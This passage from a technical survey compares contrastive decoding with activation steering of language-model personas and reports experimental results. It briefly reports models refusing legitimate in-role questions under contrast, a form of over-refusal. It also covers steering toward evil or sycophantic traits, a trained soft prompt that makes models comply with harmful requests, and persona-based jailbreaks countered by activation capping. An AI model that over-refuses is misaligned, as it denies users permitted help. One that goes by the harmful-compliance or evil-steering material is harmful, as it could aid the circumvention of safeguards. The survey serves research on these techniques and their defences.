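For O'Brien and Lewis's pair of models, with 65 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, β = 0.5 corresponds to a model of about 430 billion parameters, and β = 1 to one of about 2.8 trillion.

Their GSM8K results suggest that the linear extrapolation holds for a moderate distance and then breaks down. The 65-billion-parameter model scored 51.0 without subtraction and 44.6 at β = 1, where the extrapolation corresponds to a model of 2.8 trillion parameters. A real model of that size, trained in the same way, would be very unlikely to solve fewer problems than the 65-billion one.

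The account explains several other findings. A wider gap in size gives a longer stretch of line to extrapolate from. Two models from the same family differ mainly in size, so the subtraction extends the effect of size. If they had learned from different text, it would extend the effect of that difference too. In an example from Chang and colleagues, the small model mentions Biden more often, relative to Trump, than the large one does, so the subtraction would push the output towards Trump even where Biden is the correct answer. The same risk applies to any pair of persona models that differ in more than the persona.

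But the proof covers only some of the experiments it was meant to explain. It requires the contrast logits to have less weight than the target logits. O'Brien and Lewis's settings meet this condition. Li and colleagues' settings don't, because they used equal weights for the OPT models and, for GPT-2, sharpened the contrast distribution in a way that doubled its weight. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain why such strong settings helped with some creative writing.

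#### Missing the obvious answer

Extrapolating logits has a characteristic failure, which Chang and colleagues call "obvious blindness". Their example is an easy question whose clues point to bees. Both models give "Bees" a high probability, but only the large model gives some probability to "Invertebrates", a rarer word that fits the clues less well. The subtraction therefore ranks "Invertebrates" first.

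For example, suppose the probability of "Bees" is 0.60 in the small model and 0.70 in the large one, while that of "Invertebrates" is 0.001 in the small model and 0.10 in the large one. Both words survive the cutoff at α = 0.1. At β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the large model's probability for "Bees" by the square root of 0.70/0.60, or 1.08, which gives a score of 0.76. It multiplies the probability for "Invertebrates" by the square root of 100, which gives 1.00, so the rarer word overtakes the obvious one. The small model was already right about "Bees", so its probability had little room to rise, and the formula ranks it lower as a result.

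The same thing happened to token A in the four-token example. With personas, a contrast can lower the probability of a character's most ordinary words. A six-year-old says "the" about as often as an assistant does, but an extrapolated six-year-old may say it less often than either.

Chang and colleagues' remedy, asymptotic probability decoding, also uses the models of intermediate size. For each likely token, it fits a curve to the probabilities from every model in the family. The curve levels off as model size increases, and the level it approaches is the estimated probability for an infinitely large model. Because fitting curves during generation would be slow, they fine-tuned the small model so that subtracting its predictions from the large model's gives the estimated probabilities directly. One million lines of Wikipedia were enough for this training, and generation then takes the same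 amount of computation as ordinary contrastive decoding.

They tested both methods on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, using questions whose correct answer was among its 20 most likely tokens. QASC, a set of science questions, allowed a direct check of the diagnosis, because the relevant facts can be left out of the prompt or put in. The measure was perplexity on the correct answer, where lower is better:

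| Method | Question alone | Question with the facts |
|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | 8.13 | 5.70 |
| Contrastive decoding | 7.74 | 5.69 |
| Asymptotic probability decoding | 7.77 | 5.02 |

Supplying the facts makes a question easy for a small model too. Obvious blindness should do the most damage on such questions, and on these contrastive decoding stopped helping and the new method outperformed it. The practical effect was smaller than the perplexities suggest. With the facts supplied, the model answered 86.2% of questions correctly under contrastive decoding and 87.4% under the new method.

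### Pairs tuned on wanted and unwanted text

The direction that a subtraction extends need not be size. A year before Li and colleagues, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, had used two small models that differed in their training text to control a third. Their formula combines three sets of logits:

score(i) = z_base(i) + β · (z_expert(i) − z_anti-expert(i))

The base model supplies general ability. The expert is trained further on text with the wanted quality, and the anti-expert on text with the unwanted one. Only the difference between the expert's and anti-expert's predictions affects the base model's prediction.

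Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with the words "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The anti-expert, a model tuned on toxic comments, tends to favour "her" as the next word. Suppose the base model gives "her" a probability of 0.4 and "his" 0.2, the expert gives each 0.3, and the anti-expert gives "her" 0.6 and "his" 0.2. The ratios of expert to anti-expert are then 0.5 for "her" and 1.5 for "his". Raising these ratios to the power β = 2 and multiplying by the base probabilities gives 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 for "her" and 0.2 × 2.25 = 0.45 for "his". This changes "his" from half as likely as "her" to 4.5 times as likely.

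The main experiment used an expert tuned on about 1.4 million online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and an anti-expert tuned on about 160,000 that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic. The base model, GPT-2 Large, continued each of 10,000 harmless prompts 25 times, and an automatic classifier checked whether any of the 25 continuations was toxic. Perplexity under a larger model measured fluency, with lower values for smoother text.

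| Method | At least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Expert alone | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| Base model and anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| All three, large expert and anti-expert | 12.8% | 32.4 |
| All three, small expert and anti-expert | 11.8% | 38.2 |

The combination worked much better than the expert alone, and small tuned models controlled the large one about as well as large ones did, with some loss of fluency. The method also transferred to another base model, which only needed to share the same vocabulary. OpenAI's interface for GPT-3 Ada reported the 100 highest logprobs at each position, and Liu and colleagues lowered the toxic share from 51.5% to 11.1% by adjusting only those. Human judges saw a more modest effect, rating the treated text less toxic than GPT-2's only 10% more often than the reverse.

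The version without an expert uses the base model in its place, giving (1 + β) · z_base − β · z_anti-expert, the form that O'Brien and Lewis later adopted. It reduced toxicity but made the text considerably less fluent. A second experiment, on sentiment, showed a larger weakness. Liu and colleagues tuned one model on positive film reviews and another on negative ones, about 4,000 each, and started from prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively. Using both tuned models with the base model made 36% of the continuations positive, but subtracting only the negative model made 4% positive, because most ways of making a text less negative do not make it positive. For the same reason, subtracting a default assistant from a model will not make it write like a six-year-old unless something on the target side already resembles one.

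The positive model alone did better on that measure, at 44%, but it tended to turn every text into a film review. In the three-way formula, the negative model had the same tendency, so the subtraction removed most of it. This is the main reason to tune both models on the same kind of text. For instance, a persona model trained on one character's tweets needs a contrast model trained on other people's tweets, or the result will sound as much like Twitter as like the character.

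The toxicity figures have not carried over well to other conditions. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) retested DExperts with prompts about minority groups and a different classifier. On GPT2-XL, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell only from 54% to 48%. On Falcon-7B it fell from 59% to 29%, while perplexity rose from 10.7 to 28.2. How much such a pair reduces toxicity depends on the base model, the prompts and the classifier.

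### Safe and harmful distributions

Both sets of predictions can also come from a single model. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*, ran the same model with two learned prefixes. These prefixes are soft prompts, made of numerical vectors that training adjusts directly, instead of readable words. One makes the model refuse harmful requests and the other makes it comply. Training both took a few minutes and 600 example exchanges. The method then subtracts a fraction of the logits produced with the second prefix from those produced with the first.

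Across seven models and five sets of harmful requests, the average share of harmless replies rose from 71% with an ordinary safety prompt to 92%. Contrasting with a handwritten harmful prompt gave 84%, and contrasting with no system prompt gave 85%. The models were mostly old and weakly trained for safety. On two that had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the safety prompt alone gave 98% to 100% on three of the sets, leaving almost no room for improvement.

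Their tests also confirm that the target side matters. On one set of requests, an uncensored version of Llama 2 gave harmless replies 96% of the time under the full method. When Zhang and colleagues kept the harmful prefix but removed the safe one, the rate fell to 18%. Without a safety prompt, the model already complied with most requests, so its distributions with and without the harmful prefix were much alike, and subtracting one from the other could not produce refusals that neither contained.

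Subtracting 0.4 to 0.5 of the harmful logits worked best, which is equivalent to a β between 0.67 and 1. Stronger subtraction made the replies less safe again, as it had made LLaMA worse at arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues say this happens because a large penalty also suppresses the good tokens that both distributions share.

### Several contrast models, and cleaner training text

A single contrast model represents only one set of faults, so Sen, Dasgupta and Waghela (2025), in *Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation*, propose subtracting several at once, such as one that repeats itself, one that writes too informally and one that invents facts. They suggest either averaging the penalties or penalising a token only if most of the contrast models agree on it. They report that this improves fluency, coherence and diversity over a single contrast model on news, encyclopaedia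 articles and stories.

Both rules have a drawback if each contrast model specialises in a different fault. If one of three models makes a token eight times likelier and the other two leave it unchanged, averaging their logprobs penalises the token by only a factor of two, and a majority rule would not penalise it at all. The three-way formula of Liu and colleagues would allow a separate term for each unwanted quality, with its own strength, though they mention this without testing it. In every version, each added model has to run at every token.

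Shao and colleagues used contrastive decoding to prepare training data, instead of correcting a model's output each time someone uses it. They rewrote toxic text this way, then fine-tuned other models on the rewritten version. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters did the rewriting, with an instruction to preserve the meaning. They subtracted the predictions of a smaller Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, that had been fine-tuned on the hateful sentences.

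They replaced the fixed β with a strength that depends on how far the two distributions differ at each token. The method changes little when the models nearly agree, and penalises more tokens more heavily as they diverge. It penalises only tokens that the toxic model makes likelier than the rewriting model does, and leaves all other logits unchanged. This avoids rewarding a strange word merely because the toxic model makes it unlikely. The penalty is proportional to the absolute size of the toxic model's raw logit, which is questionable because adding a constant to all of a model's logits changes those sizes without changing any probability. The strength of the correction therefore depends partly on an arbitrary zero point.

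After fine-tuning on the rewritten text, GPT2-XL produced at least one toxic continuation for 18% of prompts, compared with 54% before and 42% for the best competing methods. In a separate test with a single sampling temperature, rewriting with the instruction alone led to a rate of 48%, and adding the subtraction lowered it to 26%. The fine-tuned model's output also became less varied, with the measure of distinct word pairs falling from 0.43 to 0.22.

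The benefit depended on the size of the rewriting model. With 7 billion parameters instead of 3 billion, the contrast barely changed toxicity and slightly lowered the quality of the text. Shao and colleagues found that larger models removed about as much toxicity with the instruction alone, so the subtraction added little.

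## Contrasting two prompts in one model and setting the strength

One model can supply both sides of a contrast if it is run with two different prompts, as Zhang and colleagues did with safe and harmful prefixes. For a persona, the target prompt describes the character. The contrast prompt is usually either a default prompt ("You are a helpful assistant") or a description of the opposite character.

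With one model, the vocabularies always match and the two sides can't differ in size or training text, as they can with a pair of models. The subtraction therefore amplifies only the difference between the prompts. That difference may still include more than the persona. For example, a long, formal persona prompt also differs from a one-line default in length and tone.

Contrasting two prompts in one model requires a second full run for every token, which roughly doubles the computation. Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *PromptCD*, measured 1.65 to 1.79 times the usual time per token on three Llama models. The small contrast model that O'Brien and Lewis used added far less computation.

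### From image captions to system prompts

The method came to language models from image generation, where it is known as classifier-free guidance. Image generators often ignored part of a caption. One remedy used a separate classifier to estimate the probability P(c | x) that a caption c belongs to an image x, and favoured images for which this was high:

P(x) × P(c | x)^γ

By Bayes' rule, P(c | x) is proportional to P(x | c) / P(x), the same kind of ratio that Choi and Li used to choose examples. Putting this ratio into the formula makes the classifier unnecessary:

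P(x | c)^γ / P(x)^(γ − 1)

Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied the formula to text, with a prompt in place of the caption. If γ = 1 + β, the formula gives the score O'Brien and Lewis used, except that the target is the model with the prompt and the contrast is the same model without it. An image generator needs special training to work without a caption, but a language model can continue any text, so the software just leaves out the prompt.

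In one example, GPT4All, an open chat model, had a system prompt to respond enthusiastically, and the user asked about the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Ordinary sampling produced a sober summary. At β = 4, the reply began "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!" and then explained the affair.

Most of the tests used β = 0.5 on standard benchmarks. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word, LLaMA-7B rose from 73.6% to 81.3%. On TriviaQA it fell from 56.0% to 52.7%, and the three larger LLaMA models also lost points. On school mathematics, a weak contrast raised accuracy and made more answers end in a readable result. With a strong contrast, the answers were still well formed, but more of them were wrong.

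Sanchez and colleagues also let the contrast side have its own prompt, which they called a negative prompt and which could name the behaviour to move away from. Later methods differ mainly in how they write the pair of prompts. Fu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, generated the pair automatically. They sampled several replies to each question and scored them with a reward model, a network trained to rate one quality such as harmlessness. They then showed the model the best and worst replies as examples, collected even better and worse ones, and repeated this until the pool stopped changing. They gave the extremes to a stronger model, which wrote one instruction to encourage the best replies and one to encourage the worst. This could help with a persona that is easier to recognise than to describe, if there is a reliable way to score it.

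Bi and colleagues wrote their pairs by hand. In each pair, one prompt is an instruction to answer from a supplied passage, and the other is an instruction to rely on the model's own knowledge. In one example, a prompt changed the distribution but not the answer. They told Llama 2 that the official language of France is English, then asked for the official language of a Frenchman's country. The new information raised the logit of "English" from 12.2 to 17.1 and lowered that of "French" from 19.3 to 17.6, but greedy decoding still chose "French". Contrasting these two sets of logits would reverse the order at a β of only 0.1, because it amplifies both changes.

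Much of the benefit can come from the target prompt alone. On questions with false passages, Llama 2 gave the passage's answer 43.4% of the time without special instructions, 74.6% with the better of two prompts from earlier work, and 76.0% with Bi and colleagues' contrast. The contrast had a larger effect on remembered answers, which fell from 15.4% with that prompt to 6.4%. In their safety tests, the model resisted 40.6% of attacks without a safety prompt and 96.7% with the contrast, so the comparison doesn't show how much the subtraction added.

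### Five models, five benchmarks, three strengths

Dong and colleagues, whose six-year-old knew the melting point of iron, ran the broadest test of persona prompts against a default assistant. They used three Qwen-2.5 models, Llama-3.1-8B and a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, all post-trained, at β = 0, 1 and 2. Their formula has no plausibility cutoff. The five benchmarks were:

- IFEval, which checks instructions that a program can verify, such as using no commas or writing at least 300 words.
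- OffTopicEval, which assigns the model a narrow role, such as medical assistant, and counts how often it answers questions inside the role and refuses those outside it. The test used 2,100 questions from 21 domains.
- A test of reversed ability, in which the model solves school mathematics problems as a strong or a weak student.
- Prompt-Steering, which gives the model statements that describe a persona and measures how far its answers to profiling questions move, across 32 dimensions of personality, politics, ethics and risk.
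- A readability test, in which the model writes as someone aged 6, 12, 18 or 25.

The percentages for the first three benchmarks, at β = 0 / 1 / 2, were:

| Model | All instructions followed | In-role questions answered | Off-topic questions refused | Correct as strong student | Correct as weak student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.8 / 65.0 / 60.3 | 53.3 / 36.5 / 25.1 | 65.5 / 76.2 / 86.0 | 91.0 / 89.5 / 83.0 | 88.0 / 46.5 / 30.0 |
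| Qwen-2.5-14B | 66.9 / 68.0 / 61.0 | 88.8 / 83.8 / 75.0 | 33.1 / 46.5 / 59.2 | 92.5 / 90.0 / 75.5 | 91.0 / 31.5 / 11.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 68.3 / 70.4 / 65.6 | 90.4 / 79.9 / 73.1 | 51.9 / 61.3 / 78.6 | 95.0 / 96.5 / 83.0 | 94.5 / 44.5 / 21.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8 / 80.3 / 76.7 | 98.9 / 72.5 / 43.9 | 17.9 / 60.6 / 80.7 | 83.5 / 75.5 / 65.5 | 43.0 / 12.5 / 12.5 |
| Olmo-32B | 78.9 / 81.5 / 73.9 | 80.3 / 66.0 / 61.0 | 50.3 / 75.5 / 77.2 | 89.0 / 88.0 / 81.5 | 19.0 / 13.0 / 10.5 |

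The weak student gives the clearest evidence that the contrast brings out a persona. With the prompt alone, Qwen-2.5-14B solved 91% of the problems as a weak student and 92.5% as a strong one, so the instruction barely affected its score. At β = 1, the weak student's score fell to 31.5%, while the strong student's fell by only 2.5 points. At β = 2, the weak student scored 11%, but the strong student had also fallen to 75.5%, so some of the weak student's further decline may come from general damage to the model's mathematical ability. The scores also don't show whether the wrong answers resemble the mistakes that struggling students make.

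Instruction-following improved in every model at β = 1, by an average of 3.1 points (the paper's text gives 5.2, but its own scores don't support that). At β = 2, four of the five models did worse than with no contrast. The table is consistent with Dong and colleagues' suggestion that a small β is enough when an instruction is compatible with being a helpful assistant, and that behaviour opposed to the assistant's training needs a larger one.

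With the default prompt as the contrast, all five models answered fewer legitimate questions in restricted roles as β increased, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 98.9% to 43.9%. The paper describes the results more favourably, stating that models kept answering these questions or even answered more of them. A prompt that limits the model to medicine probably makes refusal somewhat more likely after any question, and the contrast amplifies this along with the prompt's other effects.

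An explicit opposite prompt, describing an overly helpful assistant that answers everything regardless of its role, largely solved this problem. With it, Llama answered 97.1% of in-role questions at β = 2 and refused 55.3% of off-topic ones. But it refused only 3.5% of off-topic questions written to trick it, compared with 30.4% when the contrast was the default prompt. The other four models refused fewer trick questions than they did without any contrast. The choice of contrast prompt therefore affected which errors the models made, and neither prompt was better on every type of question.

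On Prompt-Steering, contrast made a single persona statement more effective in every model. It raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score from 0.60 to 0.73, on a scale from 0 to 1. But five statements without contrast scored 0.85 on the same model, and they beat one statement with contrast in all the other models too. When a persona can be described at greater length, it makes sense to try that first, since it needs only one run of the model per token.

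The readability results show that one β does not suit every persona. When told to write as a six-year-old, Qwen-2.5-14B produced text at about an eighth-grade level, though the target was second grade. At β = 2, its text was still above a sixth-grade level. With one of the prompts for an 18-year-old, the same change in β took its text from 2.4 grades too difficult to 2.9 grades too easy.

These experiments all ran at temperature 0, so each score is based on one greedy answer per question. The scores measure behaviour and do not test whether the contrasted distribution matches that of any group of people.

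### Gains with another cause

A higher score after subtraction does not prove that the subtraction worked as intended. The most direct challenge concerns models that read images as well as text, which sometimes describe objects that are not in the picture. Several contrastive methods try to prevent this by subtracting the predictions the model makes when given a degraded input. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) traced the reported improvements to two side effects.

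Subtracting the predictions a model makes from a blurred image can raise its accuracy by shifting its answers in a single direction. The usual test consists of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", and half of the correct answers are "yes". On one set of questions, LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" only 39.2% of the time. It answered "yes" even less often when the image was blurred with noise, so subtracting those predictions raised the share of "yes" answers to 46.4% and accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another set, where the model already answered "yes" too often, the same method lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%. Yin and colleagues obtained comparable gains by adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt.

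The other side effect came from the plausibility cutoff. Asked about a cell phone that was not in the picture, the model gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so ordinary sampling would answer wrongly about one time in eleven. With α = 0.1, the threshold is 9.12%, so the cutoff removes "yes" and the model always answers this question correctly, with or without subtraction.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, extended the criticism to longer text. They measured how many of LLaVA-1.5's image captions mentioned an absent object, and replaced parts of the method with substitutes that contain no information about the image:

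| How the model chose tokens | Captions with an absent object |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4% |
| Contrast with a noisy image, plus cutoff | 57.2% |
| Cutoff alone | 53.4% |
| Random adjustments of similar size, plus cutoff | 51.4% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% |

The subtraction did worse than random numbers. On yes-or-no questions, adding the same constant in favour of "yes" every time also beat all three contrastive methods that Bendre and colleagues tested.

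One of those methods is close to a persona contrast, because it keeps the image intact and puts a misleading role instruction in the contrast prompt. It had almost no effect on yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in the image. The model's internal activations indicated the object's presence or absence about equally well under both prompts, so the subtraction cancelled that information. The contrast lowered the log-odds of "yes" by 0.17 when the object was absent and by 0.06 when it was present. That difference was far too small to matter, given the model's typical margin of 3.16 between the two answers.

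This criticism only partly applies to persona prompts. Dong and colleagues compared greedy answers with other greedy answers and used no cutoff, so their gains can't be due to a cutoff or a less random choice of tokens. At β = 1, only the weak student's score fell sharply, whereas a general loss of ability would have lowered both students' scores. The cutoff also did not account for O'Brien and Lewis's gains with many sampled answers.

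The results for restricted roles are more open to question. At β = 1, Llama's refusal rate rose by 43 percentage points on off-topic questions, but also by 26 points on legitimate ones. Adding a constant to the logits of words that begin a refusal might work just as well, but Dong and colleagues did not report such a control.

### Choosing the prompts and β

A sensible first step is to give the two prompts the same form and about the same length. Several paraphrases are worth testing, since a result that depends on one wording is weak evidence about the persona. Dong and colleagues tried five versions of the instruction-following prompts on Qwen-2.5-7B. Scores ranged from 56.8% to 63.8% without a contrast and from 65.0% to 68.6% at β = 1. The contrast made the exact wording matter less, and the wording that scored highest without it improved the least.

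The next step is a sweep, which runs the same questions at several strengths with everything else held constant. Dong and colleagues recommend starting between 0.5 and 1. Bi and colleagues' sweep supports this range. They tested coefficients of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which convert to β values of 0.25, 1 and 4, and the middle value did best in all three areas they tested. For honesty on Llama 2, the average scores were 39.6, 46.8 and 44.9, respectively.

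The sweep should also include weak settings, because the effect need not grow smoothly from zero. *STEER-Away* (Trache, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft, varied β from 0.25 to 2.2 on Llama-3.1-8B to try to match the toxicity of replies to individual users' preferences. Subtracting a hostile prompt moved replies about 15% further from the target at β = 0.25 and about 10% closer at β = 2.2. Trache suggests that weak steering could not overcome the model's habits, but that would explain replies staying the same better than it explains them getting worse. The thesis used automatic toxicity scores, so the exact β at which the effect reverses matters less than the reversal itself.

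Each strength should also be tested on a held-out task that the persona should not affect. Trache used 1,000 multiple-choice questions of general knowledge. The model lost less than 1% of its accuracy when the software added the difference between the logits from a respectful prompt and a hostile prompt to the model's ordinary logits. It lost more when the software subtracted only the hostile prompt's logits. Arithmetic would work as a held-out task for a character defined by its politics, but not for a weak student, for whom the strong-student persona can serve as the check instead. A reasonable choice is the smallest β that reliably produces the persona before the held-out score starts to fall.

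Software that samples from the contrasted distribution also needs the cutoff. To check that the output still made sense, Bi and colleagues counted how often it contained either the passage's answer or the one the model remembered. For Llama 2, the figure was 78.9% without a contrast, 77.8% with the contrast and the cutoff, and 30.7% with the contrast but no cutoff.

Several baselines then show whether the subtraction is responsible for the result:

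| Baseline | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The persona prompt at β = 0 | The prompt is enough by itself |
| A longer persona prompt at β = 0 | A better description would do the same for half the computation |
| The persona prompt with the cutoff but no subtraction | Removing unlikely tokens causes the gain |
| The persona prompt at a matched temperature | The contrast only makes the distribution sharper |
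| A constant or random adjustment of similar size | Any push would have helped |

*Persona Switch* (Kim, Yang and Jung, 2026) generates each step of an answer twice, with and without a persona prompt, and keeps one version rather than subtracting one from the other. It chooses the version in which the most likely token has the larger average lead over the second most likely. Across five reasoning tests, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 69.7% with the plain prompt to 74.5%. As a control, choosing between the two versions at random gave 71.5%, even though the persona prompt alone gave 67.6%. More than a third of the gain therefore came from mixing the prompts without any information about which version of a step was better.

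The temperature baseline matters because contrasting two prompts can have the same effect as lowering the temperature. Sanchez and colleagues found that guidance lowers the entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. In the extreme case, where the contrast prompt gives every surviving token the same probability, the formula reduces to the target probabilities raised to the power 1 + β and rescaled. This is the target distribution at temperature 1 / (1 + β), so at β = 1 the contrast only halves the temperature. O'Brien and Lewis chose the (1 + β) form to keep the contrast strength separate from the sampling temperature, but it can't prevent this sharpening.

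To match the temperatures, one measures the average entropy of the contrasted distribution over many positions, then adjusts the temperature of the plain persona prompt until the two averages are equal. Both versions should use the same cutoff. In Bi and colleagues' notation, the contrasted distribution is flatter, so the matching temperature may be above 1.

The invented probabilities for the melting point of iron show what the comparison can reveal. With α = 0.1, four tokens survive under the six-year-old's prompt, assuming that none of the unlisted tokens reaches the threshold. Contrasting with the default assistant at β = 0.5 gives one distribution, and lowering the temperature of the child's prompt to about 0.44 gives another with the same entropy:

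| Next token | Child's prompt after the cutoff | Contrast at β = 0.5 | Child's prompt at temperature 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| " 1" (the start of 1,538) | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| " about" | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| " a" | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| " really" | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.14 |

The two adjusted distributions are equally sharp, but lowering the temperature makes the assistant's precise figure more likely, while the contrast makes the child's "really" more likely. If a real persona gave similar answers under both adjustments, the contrast would have added little beyond the effect of a lower temperature.

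## Steering a model through its internal activations

Contrastive decoding adjusts scores that a model has already computed, while activation steering changes the numbers inside the network, called activations, that lead to those scores. For each token, a model keeps a list of several thousand activations, known as the residual stream. Each layer computes results from this list and adds them to it, and the final step turns the list into logits. Adding a suitable direction to the residual stream partway through the layers can make a model sound more like a certain character, even if the prompt never mentions that character.

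### Finding the direction

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts that call for opposite behaviour, such as a six-year-old's and an assistant's, and have the model answer the same questions under both.
2. Choose a layer and record the activations there during each answer.
3. Average the activations for each kind of prompt and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the steering vector, v.
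4. Give the model an ordinary prompt and, as it generates each token, add a multiple of v to its activations at the chosen layer.

If h stands for the original activations and λ for the steering coefficient, the last step is

h′ = h + λv

A positive λ strengthens the behaviour and a negative λ weakens it. An early method, Activation Addition, used a single pair of prompts and added the vector at one token position, according to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026). Its successor, Contrastive Activation Addition, averages over many pairs.

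Averaging removes accidental differences between prompts but not systematic ones. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that the result can also reflect differences in length, syntax and answer format, as with contrasted prompts.

### Shifting the last layer or an earlier one

The effect of the vector depends on where it enters. The output matrix has one row uᵢ for every token in the vocabulary, and a token's logit is the inner product of its row with the final activations, zᵢ = uᵢ · h. (Real models rescale the activations just before this step, which the formula leaves out.) Adding λv at this point gives

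zᵢ′ = uᵢ · h + λ(uᵢ · v)

The second term does not depend on the text. Suppose uᵢ · v is 2 for " really" and −1 for " 1". At λ = 1, steering then multiplies the odds of " really" against " 1" by e³, or about 20, both after "Iron melts at" and after "Chapter", where " really" makes no sense.

By the same algebra, contrastive decoding is a form of last-layer steering. If v is the difference between the final activations under two prompts at the current position, adding βv to the activations under the target prompt gives exactly the (1 + β) score. Contrastive decoding computes a new vector for every token, whereas ordinary steering reuses one average vector.

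A vector added at an earlier layer passes through all later layers. For a small λ, the change in the logits is approximately λJ(x)v, where J(x) is a matrix describing how strongly the remaining layers respond to small changes in their input. This response depends on the text x, so the same vector might favour " really" after "Iron melts at" and have almost no effect after "Chapter". The altered activations at earlier tokens can also affect later ones.

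This makes an early vector more flexible but harder to interpret. The logit lens multiplies a vector directly by the output matrix to show which tokens it seems to promote. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) cites earlier work in which this method did not show the expected tokens for early- and middle-layer vectors for backtracking, which is when a model revises its own reasoning.

### Persona vectors

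Anthropic's persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, automate the procedure. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of a trait. Software writes five instructions that encourage the trait, five that discourage it, and a set of questions. A judge model discards answers that did not follow their instruction, and the method computes the two averages from the rest. Developers can also use the vector to monitor how strongly a model's activations point in its direction, without steering the model.

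Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran the original code on three small open models. They tested three traits: evil, sycophantic (too eager to agree) and hallucinating (inventing facts). A judge rated each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The average trait scores were:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
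| Persona vector, as coherent as the prompted answers | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Persona vector, at a coherence of 80 | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |

At equal coherence, the vector produced less than half as much of the trait as the prompt. It produced more than the prompt only on Qwen2.5-7B, and only at the lower coherence.

### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* applied the same averaging to whole characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. It computed a vector for each of 275 roles from the answers in which a model had taken on that role. Only 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among these vectors. The most important direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators and consultants. The default assistant was close to the evaluators and consultants.

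The axis is the average activation of the default assistant minus the average of the role vectors. Steering away from the assistant made models take on roles more completely. When Qwen was playing an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named the laboratory that developed it, but with steering it described being born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose that had little to do with the assigned role. Steering away from the assistant therefore makes other characters more likely in general, but the prompt still has to specify which one.

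Models also drifted along the axis without any steering, particularly in conversations about a user's emotional troubles or the model's own nature. To limit this, the researchers used a conditional form of steering called activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length one, and τ is the minimum value for h · v. If h · v is 3 and τ is 5, the formula adds 2v to h, which raises h · v to 5. If h · v is already 7, nothing changes.

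The researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts that used a persona to elicit harmful answers. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers, or 16 of Llama's 80, reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no measured loss in instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics or emotional intelligence. The researchers chose these settings based on results from the same tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new prompts. None of the three was a frontier model, and none was using step-by-step reasoning.

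### Steering three attention heads

Standard ability tests can miss the damage that steering does. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas, including evil, humorous, passionate and hallucinating ones. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except the hallucinating one, even when the steering was strong enough to make the models' writing incoherent.

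Izawa and colleagues suspected that the residual stream was the wrong place to intervene, because it carries facts, grammar and style together. They looked for the source of the persona in the attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. For each head, they computed a steering vector from its output alone and measured how much it contributed to the vector for the whole attention layer. Three heads in layer 20 of Qwen and three in layer 14 of Llama stood out for all six personas. Switching off heads with large contributions in Qwen sharply reduced its ability to follow a persona prompt but left coherence and MMLU scores stable.

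They then compared five places to steer by the average trait score each could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. Steering Qwen toward humor scored 60.7 at the three heads, 29.6 at the residual stream just after attention, and 17.8 at the residual stream after the full layer. Across six personas, each strengthened and weakened, the heads did best in 11 of 12 cases on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama.

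The exceptions were attempts to make Llama evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up. For these, steering the residual stream after attention worked better. In two larger models with different designs, the relevant heads were spread over several layers, so the result with three heads may not carry over to the largest models.

### Can steering match a prompt?

*AxBench*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma models. A judge gave each answer three separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was their harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three is zero.

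| Method | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.894 |
| Best fine-tuning method | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |

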